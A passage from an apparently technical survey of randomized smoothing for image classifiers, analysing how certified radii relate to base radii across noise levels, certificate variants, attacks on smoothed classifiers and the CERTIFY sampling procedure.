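The proof gives no rate, and its upper bound is very weak in high dimensions. Noise has a typical length of σ√n, and √n is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. With d = 0.2 and σ = 0.01, a typical noise vector has length 0.55, and nearly all are longer than d, so the upper bound on μ is about 1. The bound falls below one half only when σ is less than about 0.0036, and it is useful only when σ is well below that value.

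The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality that Ford and colleagues use leads to a more convenient form of the same condition. At least half of all noisy copies lie within R of an error, if μ is below one half. About half of the copies also lie within σ√n of x. These two groups must overlap or at least touch, so there is a path from x to an error no longer than σ√n + R. Hence

R ≥ d − σ√n

whenever the right-hand side is positive. To guarantee that R is within 5% of a base radius of 0.2, this inequality requires σ to be about 0.00018 or less for CIFAR-10.

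Such tiny noise levels are really necessary for some classifiers. The worst case for a given d is a correct region that is just a ball of radius d around x. For d = 0.2 and n = 3,072:

| σ | Typical noise length | Guaranteed R | Actual R for the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.222 | None | None |
| 0.003 | 0.166 | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.145 | 0.170 |
| 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.194 | 0.199 |

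Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, studied the same shape in fewer dimensions. A ball of radius 1 keeps its label under smoothing only up to σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and σ = 0.141 in fifty. They also describe a certified radius at the ball's centre that rises with σ before it falls. With exact probabilities, R does not rise from small σ, because it tends to the ball's own radius as σ shrinks to zero and can never exceed that radius when the correct region is convex. A ceiling on the computed pA, from finite samples or rounding, would produce the rise they describe.

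If the boundary is flat, R equals d at every noise level, so no limit on σ is needed. Gently curved boundaries are an intermediate case. If the correct region is a large ball of radius ρ and x is near its edge, R falls short of d by about (σ√n)²/(2ρ). In the earlier example, with a ball of radius 200 and a base radius of 0.5, R was only 0.02 at σ = 0.25. Reducing σ to 0.05 cuts the shortfall by a factor of 25 and raises R to 0.48. The typical noise length at that σ is still 2.8, more than five times the base radius, so the inequality above gives no guarantee.

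Dematteis and colleagues explain why the sideways extent matters. When a rare event happens, the noise barely passes the boundary but keeps its usual spread along it. For a flat boundary at distance 0.5 and σ = 0.1, a noisy copy that crosses the boundary typically lands only about 0.02 beyond it. The noise still spreads by 0.1 in every direction along the boundary, which adds up to a distance of about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image.

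Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, reach a similar conclusion about pA. They estimate it by replacing a network with its linear approximation at x. For quadratic boundaries, they prove an error bound that shrinks as the noise shrinks and as the curvature falls relative to the slope. They scale the noise by the number of dimensions, so their σ is the typical length of the whole noise vector, and this length must be small. Their result supports the match between R and d less than it may seem to, because it limits the absolute error in a probability. When μ is a few parts in ten million, even an error of one in a thousand in pA would make R badly wrong.

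The limit also provides no efficient way to compute the base radius. Ordinary sampling cannot observe the limit because errors become too rare. For a flat decision boundary at distance 0.2 and σ = 0.001, the error probability is about 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁹. At small σ, the errors close to the nearest one determine μ, so an efficient estimate of μ has to locate them first. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, do this by using adversarial attacks to direct their sampling, and they acknowledge that the method depends on how effective the attacks are.

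### The limit for soft smoothing

Small noise has a very different effect on an average of confidence scores. As σ shrinks, the noisy copies close in on x. If the scores are continuous, the average tends to s(x), the base model's top confidence on the clean input. That confidence is normally below 1, so Φ⁻¹(s(x)) is a fixed finite number, and

R = σΦ⁻¹(smoothed confidence) ≈ σΦ⁻¹(s(x)) → 0

At σ = 0.001, the default in the experiments of Qu and colleagues, a confidence of 0.99 gives a radius of about 0.0023 and a confidence of 0.9999 gives about 0.0037. A confidence equal to the largest single-precision number below 1 gives about 0.0053. The formula does not include the distance to the nearest error, so inputs with base radii of 0.5 and 0.05 get the same value if their confidences are equal. An input whose top confidence is below one half gets a negative value, which certifies nothing, however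 far away its nearest error is.

A flat boundary makes the contrast with hard labels exact. Suppose the model's confidence in its label at a distance t inside the boundary is Φ(kt), where k measures how steeply confidence rises. Averaging over Gaussian noise then gives a certified radius of

R = d · kσ / √(1 + k²σ²)

With d = 0.3 and k = 10, the clean confidence is 0.9987, and the two kinds of smoothing compare as follows.

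| σ | Hard-label R | Soft R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.299 |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.212 |
| 0.01 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| 0.001 | 0.300 | 0.003 |

The soft radius is close to d only when σ is large compared with 1/k, the distance over which confidence changes. If the boundary is curved, σ must also be small enough that the curvature has little effect, and there may be no σ that meets both requirements.

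As σ shrinks to zero, every soft radius shrinks in proportion to σ, so the ranking of inputs by soft radius tends to their ranking by the base model's top confidence. In the flat example, Φ⁻¹(s(x)) equals kd, so inputs near the same boundary with the same steepness are still ranked correctly. If the steepness varies, the order can be wrong. For example, an input with d = 0.5 and k = 4.65 has a confidence of 0.99, while one with d = 0.1 and k = 37.2 has a confidence of 0.9999. At σ = 0.001, the second input gets the larger soft radius, though its nearest error is five times closer.

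With more than two classes, the ranking of inputs by confidence can change even when no decision boundary moves. Networks usually turn raw scores into confidences with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose one input has a single serious rival label, 2 points below the top score, and another has nine rivals, each 4 points below. Their confidences are 0.881 and 0.858. Doubling all the network's raw scores changes no label anywhere, so every base radius stays the same, but the confidences become 0.982 and 0.997. The order has reversed, so at most one of the two orders can match that of the base radii.

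Qu and colleagues describe a pixel's certified radius as a sign of its "intrinsic" confidence, and they argue that hiding this information would require equal scores for all labels. That description fits the small-noise limit of soft smoothing better than Remark 3 does. They also find that their attack performs steadily across a range of small σ, as expected if ranking pixels by radius already gave the same order as ranking them by confidence.

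Whether Remark 3 is true therefore depends on which radius it refers to. Qu and colleagues' definition describes the true radii, and for these the small-noise claim is correct for both kinds of smoothing when scores are continuous. Sufficiently small noise leaves f's label in the lead at any distance less than d and another label in the lead at errors just beyond d, so the true smoothed radius tends to d. The computed radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) also tends to d with hard labels and exact probabilities, but it tends to zero with soft smoothing, so the claim is false for the number that Qu and colleagues compute. Their method can still use the order of the confidences at small σ, but how well that order matches the base radii is an empirical question.

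## What happens when the noise is large

As σ grows, pA depends less on the nearest error and more on how f labels a wide region around the input. At σ = 1, a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has length 55. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is also the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. Almost every noisy copy then lies far outside the set of valid images, so pA depends on the labels that f gives to points outside that set.

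As σ grows, the label probabilities also depend less on the exact position of x. For any label, Φ⁻¹ of its probability differs by at most ‖x − x′‖₂/σ between inputs x and x′. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) uses this lemma to build a certificate. If a label has probability 0.5 at x, its probability at an input 0.5 away is at most 0.69 when σ = 1 and at most 0.52 when σ = 10.

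*Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which g returns the label that fills the most volume. In an unbounded space, the relevant quantity is v, the fraction of directions in which f returns a given label far from x. When v exceeds one half and σ is large, pA is close to v and R is roughly σΦ⁻¹(v). A flat boundary has v = 1/2, so this term is zero and only the distance d remains. Suppose instead that label A fills a 60-degree wedge in the plane and label B fills the rest. Then B has v = 5/6, so with enough noise g returns B on both sides of the wedge's boundary, with a radius of about 0.97σ. Inputs near the tip all get roughly this radius, whatever their base radii.

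### Regions that shrink and vanish

Mohapatra and colleagues studied how smoothing changes the region of inputs that receive a given label. They call a region bounded if it fits inside a ball of finite radius. A semi-bounded region extends to infinity but still fits inside a half-space, as a cone does.

With two classes, smoothing shrinks both bounded and semi-bounded decision regions at any noise level. If a point is on the surface of the smallest ball containing a bounded region, the whole region lies on one side of the hyperplane tangent to the ball at that point. With noise added, the point therefore lands in the region less than half the time, so the smoothed classifier g gives it the other label. The same argument applies to a semi-bounded region unless it is a half-space.

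With enough noise, a bounded region vanishes altogether. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that in n dimensions, with K classes, a region inside a ball of radius ρ has disappeared by

σ = ρ√(K/n)

This upper limit is cautious because it counts a point as still in the region if its label keeps a probability of at least 1/K. The short form of R requires a probability above 1/2. In a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions, no point meets that requirement once σ exceeds about ρ/√n. For CIFAR-10 images (n = 3072), a ball of radius 10 loses its majority everywhere at about σ = 0.18, even though its centre is 10 away from the nearest error.

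Images with n pixel values between 0 and 1 fit inside a ball of radius √n/2. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that if a class's region stays within that ball, no input in it has a certified radius once σ reaches 0.708, in any number of dimensions. If the region stays within the cube of valid CIFAR-10 images, a direct calculation lowers that limit to about 0.136. Yet Sun and colleagues certified the correct label for 48% of CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 1.0, with a base classifier that uses one network to remove noise and another to classify the result. The class regions of that base classifier must therefore extend far beyond the valid images.

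A semi-bounded region recedes without vanishing because, however large σ is, most noisy samples of a point deep enough inside the region stay in it. The tip of a cone recedes by a distance proportional to σ, since scaling a cone about its tip leaves it unchanged. With more than two classes, Mohapatra and colleagues prove shrinkage only for regions that fit inside a sufficiently narrow cone. For CIFAR-10, the angle between the cone's axis and its side must be less than 83.2 degrees, which still allows very wide cones.

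### Unequal losses between classes

Smoothing shrinks regions of different shapes by different amounts, so it can reduce accuracy much more on some classes than on others. To measure this, Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained without noise, and computed the accuracy for each class. The row for σ = 0 gives the base classifier's accuracy.

| σ | CIFAR-10, median class | CIFAR-10, best class | ImageNet, median class | ImageNet, best class |
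|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 96% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.12 | 15% | 100% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 72% | 10% | 82% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 98% | 0% | 56% |

At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier g had zero accuracy on at least three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes. The base classifier f was right on at least 78% of the images in every class, so f and g must disagree on at least 78% of the images in each class where g had zero accuracy.

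Networks trained on noisy images do better, but the imbalance remains. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at each noise level and smoothed them at the same level. They averaged the certified radius over all images, counting misclassified images as zero, and then over only the correctly classified images.

| σ | Worst and best class accuracy | Mean radius, all images | Mean radius, correct images |
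|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8%, 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 42.4%, 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8%, 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1.2%, 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

Cats were the worst class at σ = 0.12 and again at σ = 1.00. The results fit the geometric account, but they do not establish that cats occupy a more compact region than ships, because Mohapatra and colleagues did not measure the shapes of the networks' regions. At large σ, an image's certified radius depends heavily on its class, and this matters more than the cause for the comparison with base radii.

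### When f and g disagree

If g and f give x different labels, R and d no longer concern the same event, because R is a radius within which g is guaranteed to keep a label that f does not give x. A large R may then mean only that f makes errors on many sides of x, as with the fifteen pairs of walls.

Such radii can even rank inputs in the opposite order from their base radii. Suppose inputs lie on a line, f returns A between −0.5 and 0.5 and B elsewhere, and σ = 1. The inputs 0 and 0.4 have base radii of 0.5 and 0.1. With noise added, f returns B 62% of the time for the first and 64% for the second, so g returns B for both, with certified radii of 0.30 and 0.37. Moving from the centre toward either boundary makes B more likely, so R increases as d decreases within this interval.

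Dropping these inputs from a comparison makes the sample depend on σ. In the second table above, the mean radius of correctly labelled images rises more than fivefold between σ = 0.12 and σ = 3.00, while the mean over all images barely changes. Giving these inputs a radius of zero instead keeps the sample fixed but creates ties. If a share q of inputs has a radius of zero, about q² of all pairs are tied, so Kendall's tau, computed with all pairs in the denominator, cannot exceed about 1 − q². When half the inputs have a radius of zero, the limit is about 0.75.

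For ranking, it is better to keep f's label fixed and compute

σΦ⁻¹( P( f(x + ε) = f(x) ) )

This equals the short form of R when f's label has a majority of the votes, and it is negative when the label has less than half. In the example, it gives −0.30 for the input 0 and −0.37 for the input 0.4, which is the correct order. A negative value certifies nothing, so a study should still report how often f and g disagree. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) also holds a label fixed during the search for the best σ, and the reference classifier that supplies the label can be f itself.

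The smoothed label g(x) has to be compared with f(x), not the true label, because a count of g's mistakes misses the cases where f mislabels an image and smoothing corrects it. Abstentions also need separate treatment, because Cohen and colleagues' procedure returns no label when it cannot show that pA exceeds one half, even though f's label may still lead with, say, 45% of the votes. When Súkeník and colleagues evaluated that procedure, abstentions rose from 3.8% of inputs at σ = 0.12 to 29% at σ = 1.00, while wrong labels rose only from 14.8% to 23.8%. The fixed-label formula includes all these inputs in the ranking.

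### Rankings that depend on σ

The ranking of inputs by certified radius can change with σ, even among inputs that keep their labels. The table below compares three inputs on a line. The first is midway between two walls, the second is near a single wall, and the third is near a band of errors that begins 0.2 away and ends 1.2 away. One classifier can produce all three cases if the inputs are far enough apart. The entries use the fixed-label formula.

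| Surroundings of the input | Base radius d | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two walls | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| One wall | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Band of errors | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

At σ = 0.1, the certified radii have the same order as the base radii, so Kendall's tau is 1. Tau is 1/3 at the next two noise levels and −1 at σ = 1, where the order is reversed. Larger noise moves samples into both walls around the first input, but it also moves samples from the last input past the band in front of it to correctly labelled points.

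Real images also respond differently to σ. Sun and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 test images with one pretrained model at eight noise levels from 0.125 to 1.0 and recorded which level gave each image its largest radius. The best level varied substantially between images, and no level was best for a majority. Two images can have different best levels without their curves of R against σ crossing, but Sun and colleagues give a hypothetical pair of inputs whose curves do cross. At σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, one input has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 and the other 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so their order changes twice.

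The measured distribution depends on more than the shape of the boundary. With 10,000 noisy copies, the estimated radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ, and this limit favours large σ for any image whose copies nearly all get the same label. The model also includes a denoiser, and denoisers of this type are normally set to the amount of noise they must remove. If this one is set that way, f changes with σ, and an image has a different base radius at each noise level.

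For the same model, the choice of σ greatly affects the certified radii. Sun and colleagues certified the correct label for 86.6% of images at σ = 0.25 and 48.0% at σ = 1.0, so at least 38.6% of the images had a positive radius for the correct label only at the lower noise level. However, 19.3% of images had a radius of 1.0 or more at σ = 1.0, while none did at σ = 0.25.

### A separate noise level for each input

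No single σ suits every input, so several researchers choose a separate σ for each input. Alfarra and colleagues adjust σ by gradient ascent to maximise the certified radius at x, because a fixed σ can be too small for inputs far from the decision boundary and so large for inputs near it that g mislabels them.

Letting the noise level depend on the input changes the ranking again. R is now σ(x)Φ⁻¹(pA), so two inputs with the same pA can have different radii. If each of the three inputs in the last table is given the best of the four noise levels for it, the input with the smallest base radius has the largest certified radius (0.51), followed by the one between two walls (0.49) and the one with a single wall (0.45). None of the four fixed levels produces this order.

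Maximising over σ also biases the radii upward. With exact hard-label probabilities, R tends to d or more as σ shrinks to zero, so the largest radius over all σ is never below d. Choosing the best σ therefore removes underestimates of d but keeps all overestimates. If the correct region is convex, R never exceeds d, so the largest radius is exactly d. For other shapes, it can be much larger.

Choosing the best σ for each input also invalidates the ordinary certificate, which guarantees the label of a neighbouring input x′ only if x′ receives the same noise level as x. If x′ has its own best σ, the classifier may give it a different label even though it lies inside the ball certified around x. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) makes the same objection to input-dependent noise.

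Alfarra and colleagues address this by storing each classified input with its label and certified ball. If a new input falls inside a stored ball, it takes the stored label, and the procedure trims its ball to fit inside the stored one. If the new input falls outside every stored ball but its own ball overlaps one with a different label, the procedure trims the new ball to remove the overlap. An input's radius can therefore depend on which inputs came before it. Alfarra and colleagues found no conflicts in their experiments, but ordinary test images are usually far apart, so the experiments provide little evidence about neighbours that an attacker chooses.

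Súkeník and colleagues instead let σ vary smoothly. They require the logarithm of σ to change by at most r times the distance between two inputs, and find that r must be tiny in high dimensions. This is because the lengths of the noise vectors cluster tightly around σ√n, within about 1.3% for a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier could err only on unusually short noise vectors, which might be one noisy copy in a thousand at x, and still err on most copies at a neighbour whose σ is 5% smaller. For pA = 0.999, they show that no certificate is possible if the neighbour's σ is below 0.953 times that of x on CIFAR-10, or 0.994 times on ImageNet.

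They also prove that, for the same pA and σ at x, their certificate never exceeds the one for constant noise. In their tests, σ increased with an image's distance from its nearest training images, so the ranking partly reflected that distance. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, varying σ this way improved the certified results at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but generally worsened them at 0.50. It left the imbalance between classes almost unchanged.

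Sun and colleagues avoid the limit on gradual change by keeping σ exactly constant around each input and letting it jump elsewhere. One smoothed classifier picks σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and certifies a radius Rσ within which its choice stays the same. Another uses the chosen σ to label the image and certifies a radius Rc. The combined guarantee holds up to the smaller of Rσ and Rc, and its chance of failure is at most the sum of the two classifiers' chances. The constant σ makes this flexibility possible, although Sun and colleagues credit their method of proof. Súkeník and colleagues note that when two inputs share the same σ, the worst case is again Cohen and colleagues' linear classifier.

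An image can now rank low because the choice of σ is unstable near it, even if f's boundary is far away. The resulting loss in certified accuracy was considerable in the CIFAR-10 experiments. A perfect choice of σ, with no limit from Rσ, would have at least matched the best fixed σ at every radius. But with the same pretrained classifier, the combined method certified 41.3% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 49.5% for a fixed σ of 0.5 and 57.0% for a fixed σ of 0.25.

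## The gap between the certified radius and the smoothed classifier's true radius

The certified radius R can differ from the base radius d for two reasons. First, averaging over noise moves the decision boundary, so the smoothed classifier g may change its label closer to x or farther from x than f does. Second, the certificate gives only a lower bound on the distance at which g changes its label. A better certificate can reduce only the difference caused by the lower bound.

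### Why R is tight and still too small

Suppose there are two classes, and an opponent wants g to change its label at x + δ. The opponent may choose any f that returns label A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x, and has to decide which points get that label. A point z counts toward the required pA according to the density of the noise around x. It helps A survive the shift according to the density of the noise around x + δ. The opponent therefore gives label A to the points where the second density is lowest relative to the first. The ratio of the two is

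exp( (δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²/2) / σ² )

This depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The best choice is therefore the linear classifier from the proof of the certificate, which assigns A to every point behind a hyperplane perpendicular to δ and at distance R from x. Cohen and colleagues take this argument from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to tell which of two distributions produced a sample.

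The bound is tight because an opponent who chooses the classifier can change the prediction with any shift δ longer than R. But the opponent needs a different classifier for each direction. The half-space that is worst for a shift δ is harmless for a shift in the opposite direction, which only moves x deeper into region A. A user has only one f, but the certified radius has to hold for all of these classifiers.

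With two classes and a finite R, R equals the true smoothed radius only if the region that f labels A is a half-space, apart from a set of zero volume. Any other f assigns label A to some points outside the worst-case half-space, so A keeps more than half the votes at distance R. R therefore underestimates the true radius for every nonlinear two-class classifier, though possibly by very little.

### Which step causes the mismatch

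For the input midway between two walls at σ = 0.25, the certified radius R is 0.42 and the distance d to each wall is 0.5. If x moves to one wall, half of its noisy copies cross that wall and about 3 in 100,000 cross the other. The smoothed classifier g therefore changes its label at a distance of 0.49998, so almost all of the gap between R and d comes from the certificate. The certificate uses only pA, which is the same whether the errors lie on one side of x or both, so it assumes the worst case, a half-space with all the errors on one side.

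The thin strip of errors that starts 0.1 from x is the opposite case. As with the sliver on a line, noise lands in it too rarely to change g's label anywhere, so the true smoothed radius is infinite and smoothing hides f's error completely. Because the certificate is conservative, it gives a radius of only 0.86. This is still far above d, which is 0.1, but closer to it than the infinite radius that an exact certificate for g would give.

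Both steps matter when several pairs of walls surround x:

| Pairs of walls | Base radius d | True smoothed radius | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

R falls short of the true smoothed radius by 15% to 75%, so ranking inputs by R can change their order. For example, the input with ten pairs of walls has a larger base radius and a larger true smoothed radius than an input 0.20 from a single flat wall, where all three radii are 0.20, but it has a smaller R. A better certificate could correct that. If the single wall is 0.40 away instead, the input with ten pairs of walls still has the larger base radius, but its true smoothed radius is smaller (0.32 compared with 0.40), and no certificate for g can restore the order of the base radii.

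### Many classes

With more than two classes, the worst-case base classifier f for the full form of R has two parallel hyperplanes as its decision boundaries. It returns label A on one side of both, the runner-up on the other side of both, and other labels between them. In the earlier example with σ = 0.25, pA = 0.60 and pB = 0.10, A's boundary is 0.06 from x and the runner-up's is 0.32 from x. The full form gives 0.19, the distance to the midpoint between the boundaries, where A and the runner-up are equally likely under the noise. The short form gives 0.06, which is the base radius of this particular f.

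The short form treats all the errors as votes for a single rival, and how much this lowers the radius depends on how many labels share them. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.45 from x, and beyond it the rival labels alternate in equal strips much thinner than the noise:

| Rival labels | Base radius d | Short form | Full form | True smoothed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
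| 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 999 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.22 |

An input 0.60 from a boundary with one rival class has a smaller true smoothed radius than the last input in the table, but a larger short-form radius. The short form ranks these two inputs correctly by f's radius but not by g's. In the slab with a different label on each side, the full-form radius is closer to d than the short-form radius is. Estimating pB separately therefore gives a better bound on g's robustness, but it doesn't reliably rank inputs better by base radius.

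### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

The length of any perturbation that changes g's label is an upper bound on the true smoothed radius, and R is a lower bound. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25, using only images that g classified correctly with a certified radius. Their attack was a form of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most favours a wrong label and keeps the perturbation within a set length. It succeeded on 17% of the images within 1.5R and on 53% within 2R, so the true smoothed radius is less than 2R for about half of them. The other images may have larger radii, or the attack may have missed nearby label changes.

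In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a stronger attack that uses the certificates. While g still returns the original label, each step is longer than the certified radius at the current point, because a shorter step could not change the label. Once the label changes, the attack moves back toward x in steps that stay within the new label's certified radius. They tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with smoothed versions of an 18-layer network. The last column shows how far the successful attacks typically exceeded the certified radius.

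| Dataset | σ | Attacks that succeeded | Excess over R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 82% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 127% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 157% |

An excess of 56% means that R is at least 64% of the true smoothed radius. For ImageNet at σ = 1.0, this lower bound is only 39%, but the attack failed on nearly half of those images, so a weak attack may account for much of the difference. The attack's upper limits on g's radius are also slightly too high, because it counts only points where the new label has its own certified radius, and these lie a little beyond g's boundary.

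Cullen and colleagues suggest that certificates become looser as σ grows, though their evidence is mixed. On ImageNet, the excess rose from 127% to 157% for their own attack but fell from 211% to 188% for projected gradient descent.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, report a far larger gap. They ran three attacks that see only the predicted label on 200 ImageNet images, with up to 2,000 queries per image, and found perturbations at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. That figure compares overall levels in two separate plots, not the two lengths for each image. The attacks also targeted a practical version of g that votes over a limited number of noisy copies. Its answers are random near the boundary, which makes it harder to find where the label changes, and all three attacks did worse when the vote used fewer copies. The 30-fold figure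 is therefore poor evidence that R itself is that loose.

Maho and colleagues also examine the first step, from f to g, directly, which is rare. For one image, they found an adversarial example on f's boundary and continued in the same direction. The smoothed label did not change until about 4.0 farther on. They explain such shifts with the engineers' second-order formula, in which the boundary's curvature determines whether smoothing moves it nearer or farther away. One direction from one image is too little evidence to tell which is more common, and g may have had a nearer boundary in another direction.

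None of these attacks can prove that R is loose, because g might change its label just outside the certified ball at a point the attack missed. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test that can prove it when the noise is drawn uniformly from a ball. If the probability of the top label rises as the ball grows, the certificate must be loose at that input. The paper tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with balls of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, comparing each with a ball 0.05 larger, and the probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

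That proportion needs careful interpretation, because sampling error alone could produce a rise about half the time if the two probabilities were nearly equal. Their theoretical result is firmer. For cone-shaped boundaries, the certificate understates the top label's probability after a shift, and the understatement grows as the cone gets sharper. For sharp cones, it can approach the whole probability as the number of dimensions grows.

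### Adding the gradient

A certificate can rule out some of the opponent's classifiers if it uses more information than pA. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues add the gradient of the top label's probability at x, which gives the direction and rate of its fastest change. The gradient can be estimated from the same kind of noisy copies by averaging their noise vectors, counting each copy that doesn't keep the label as zero, and dividing by σ².

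For a given pA, a half-space has the largest possible gradient. Midway between two walls the gradient is zero, because a small move either way gains as much on one side as it loses on the other. The worst case therefore can't be a half-space. It must balance label A around x, and the worst classifier that does so is a slab with probability pA. When the input lies between two walls, f is itself this slab, so the certified radius rises from 0.42 to 0.50 and matches the true smoothed radius. With five pairs of walls the certified radius rises from 0.20 to 0.31, and with ten from 0.08 to 0.19. These are still below the true smoothed radii of 0.44 and 0.32, because a slab is a worse case than a box with the same pA.

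Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a certificate that also used all the higher derivatives at x would recover the exact region in which the top label keeps a majority, because with Gaussian noise the derivatives at one point determine the smoothed probabilities everywhere. With two classes, the certificate would then equal the true smoothed radius. This would help with the walls but not with the strip, for which the certificate would tend to infinity.

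In practice, certificates of this kind have improved only slightly on the standard one for Euclidean perturbations of the whole image. The gains were larger for perturbations of a single colour channel and for perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute changes. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that, at the usual 100,000 samples, these certificates gave Euclidean radii that were not visibly better than the standard ones.

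### Adding a second noise distribution

Li and colleagues instead measure how often f returns the top label under a second noise distribution. They then consider only classifiers that match f's probabilities under both noise distributions, and base the certificate on the one that returns the label least often after a shift. They use the second distribution only to gather information about f, so g does not change.

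In theory, one extra noise distribution is enough to close the gap. Suppose there are two classes and the second distribution covers exactly the points that f assigns to one of them. Then that class's probabilities under the two distributions determine f except on a set of zero volume, and the certified radius equals the smoothed classifier's true radius. But choosing that distribution requires knowing f's decision region, and anyone who knew the region could look for the nearest error directly.

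A second theorem assumes that f makes no errors, except on a set of zero volume, inside a ball around x that contains a fixed share of the Gaussian noise. For a suitable non-Gaussian smoothing distribution and a large enough number of dimensions n, the certified radius is then at least 0.02σ√n. If the share is one half, the ball's radius is about σ√n, so the theorem in effect assumes a base radius of at least that length and guarantees a certified radius about a fiftieth as long.

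For a 224 × 224 colour image at σ = 0.5, the ball has a radius of about 194. Any region of adversarial examples with nonzero volume inside the ball violates the assumption, however unlikely noise is to land there. Li and colleagues found by sampling that many ImageNet inputs may satisfy the assumption, but sampling can show only that errors in the ball are rare. The certificate in their experiments accounts for this uncertainty, which greatly reduces the gain.

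They evaluated 1,000 test images per dataset, divided 100,000 samples equally between the two distributions, and compared the result with a standard certificate that drew all 100,000 from one. For classifiers trained with noise as Cohen and colleagues did, the share of images certified at radius 2.0 rose from 25.5% to 34.1% on MNIST, from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet. At radius 0.5, the ImageNet share rose only from 47.0% to 48.4%. The standard radius was therefore too small for some real images. Using two distributions brings the certified radius closer to the smoothed classifier's true radius, but gives no new protection against error regions too thin for samples from either distribution to hit.

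### Adding a Lipschitz bound

If f's confidence in a label has a Lipschitz bound of L, it changes by at most L per unit of distance, so it needs a distance of at least 1/L to fall from 1 to 0. In the worst-case half-space, the confidence drops from 1 to 0 at a hyperplane, which the bound rules out. Delattre and colleagues used this in 2025 to derive a larger certified radius for soft smoothing. The method does not apply to hard labels because they change abruptly.

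In an example with L = 4, σ = 0.12 and a smoothed confidence of 0.70, the ordinary radius is 0.063. Following the ramp down to a confidence of one half gives about 0.074. The difference matters most when σ is small compared with the width of the ramp. As σ shrinks to zero, the ordinary soft radius vanishes, but the distance down the ramp tends to

(s(x) − 1/2) / L

where s(x) is f's top confidence on the clean input. This is also a lower bound on the base radius, because f cannot change its label while its confidence stays above one half. With s(x) = 0.99 and L = 4, no error can lie within 0.12 of x, even in a sliver that noise would never hit. The Lipschitz bound thus says something about f directly, which neither the gradient at x nor a second sampled probability does. However, the new certificate at an ordinary noise level still concerns g, and its radius can exceed d.

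It is hard to find a valid L that is small enough to be useful. Delattre and colleagues used gradient ascent to search for the fastest change near each input. This search can miss the maximum, so they describe their radii as approximations, not guarantees. With LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the adjusted radii on CIFAR-10 brought certified accuracy closer to accuracy under attack. Part of the remaining gap may come from the attack. They note that attacking the smoothed classifier directly would probably have lowered the measured robustness.

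Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a guaranteed L. For a LiResNet trained with noise at σ = 0.5, the product was 6, close to the local estimate of 4.8, and it guarantees a base radius of at least 0.08 at a confidence of 0.99. For a standard 110-layer network trained with the same noise, the local estimate was 19 but the product was about 9.7 billion, which guarantees a base radius of only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

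## What sampling does to the ranking

The comparisons so far used the exact value of pA. Estimating pA from a finite number of noisy copies of the input adds ties and random swaps to the ranking by certified radius, which may already differ from the ranking by base radius.

### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues' program, CERTIFY, first draws a small batch of noisy copies, 100 by default, and picks the label with the most votes. It then draws n fresh copies, 100,000 by default, and counts the votes k for that label. The second batch has to be new because the label may have won the first partly by luck, which would make its share of those votes too high on average. The first batch can be small because most of the votes usually go to one label.

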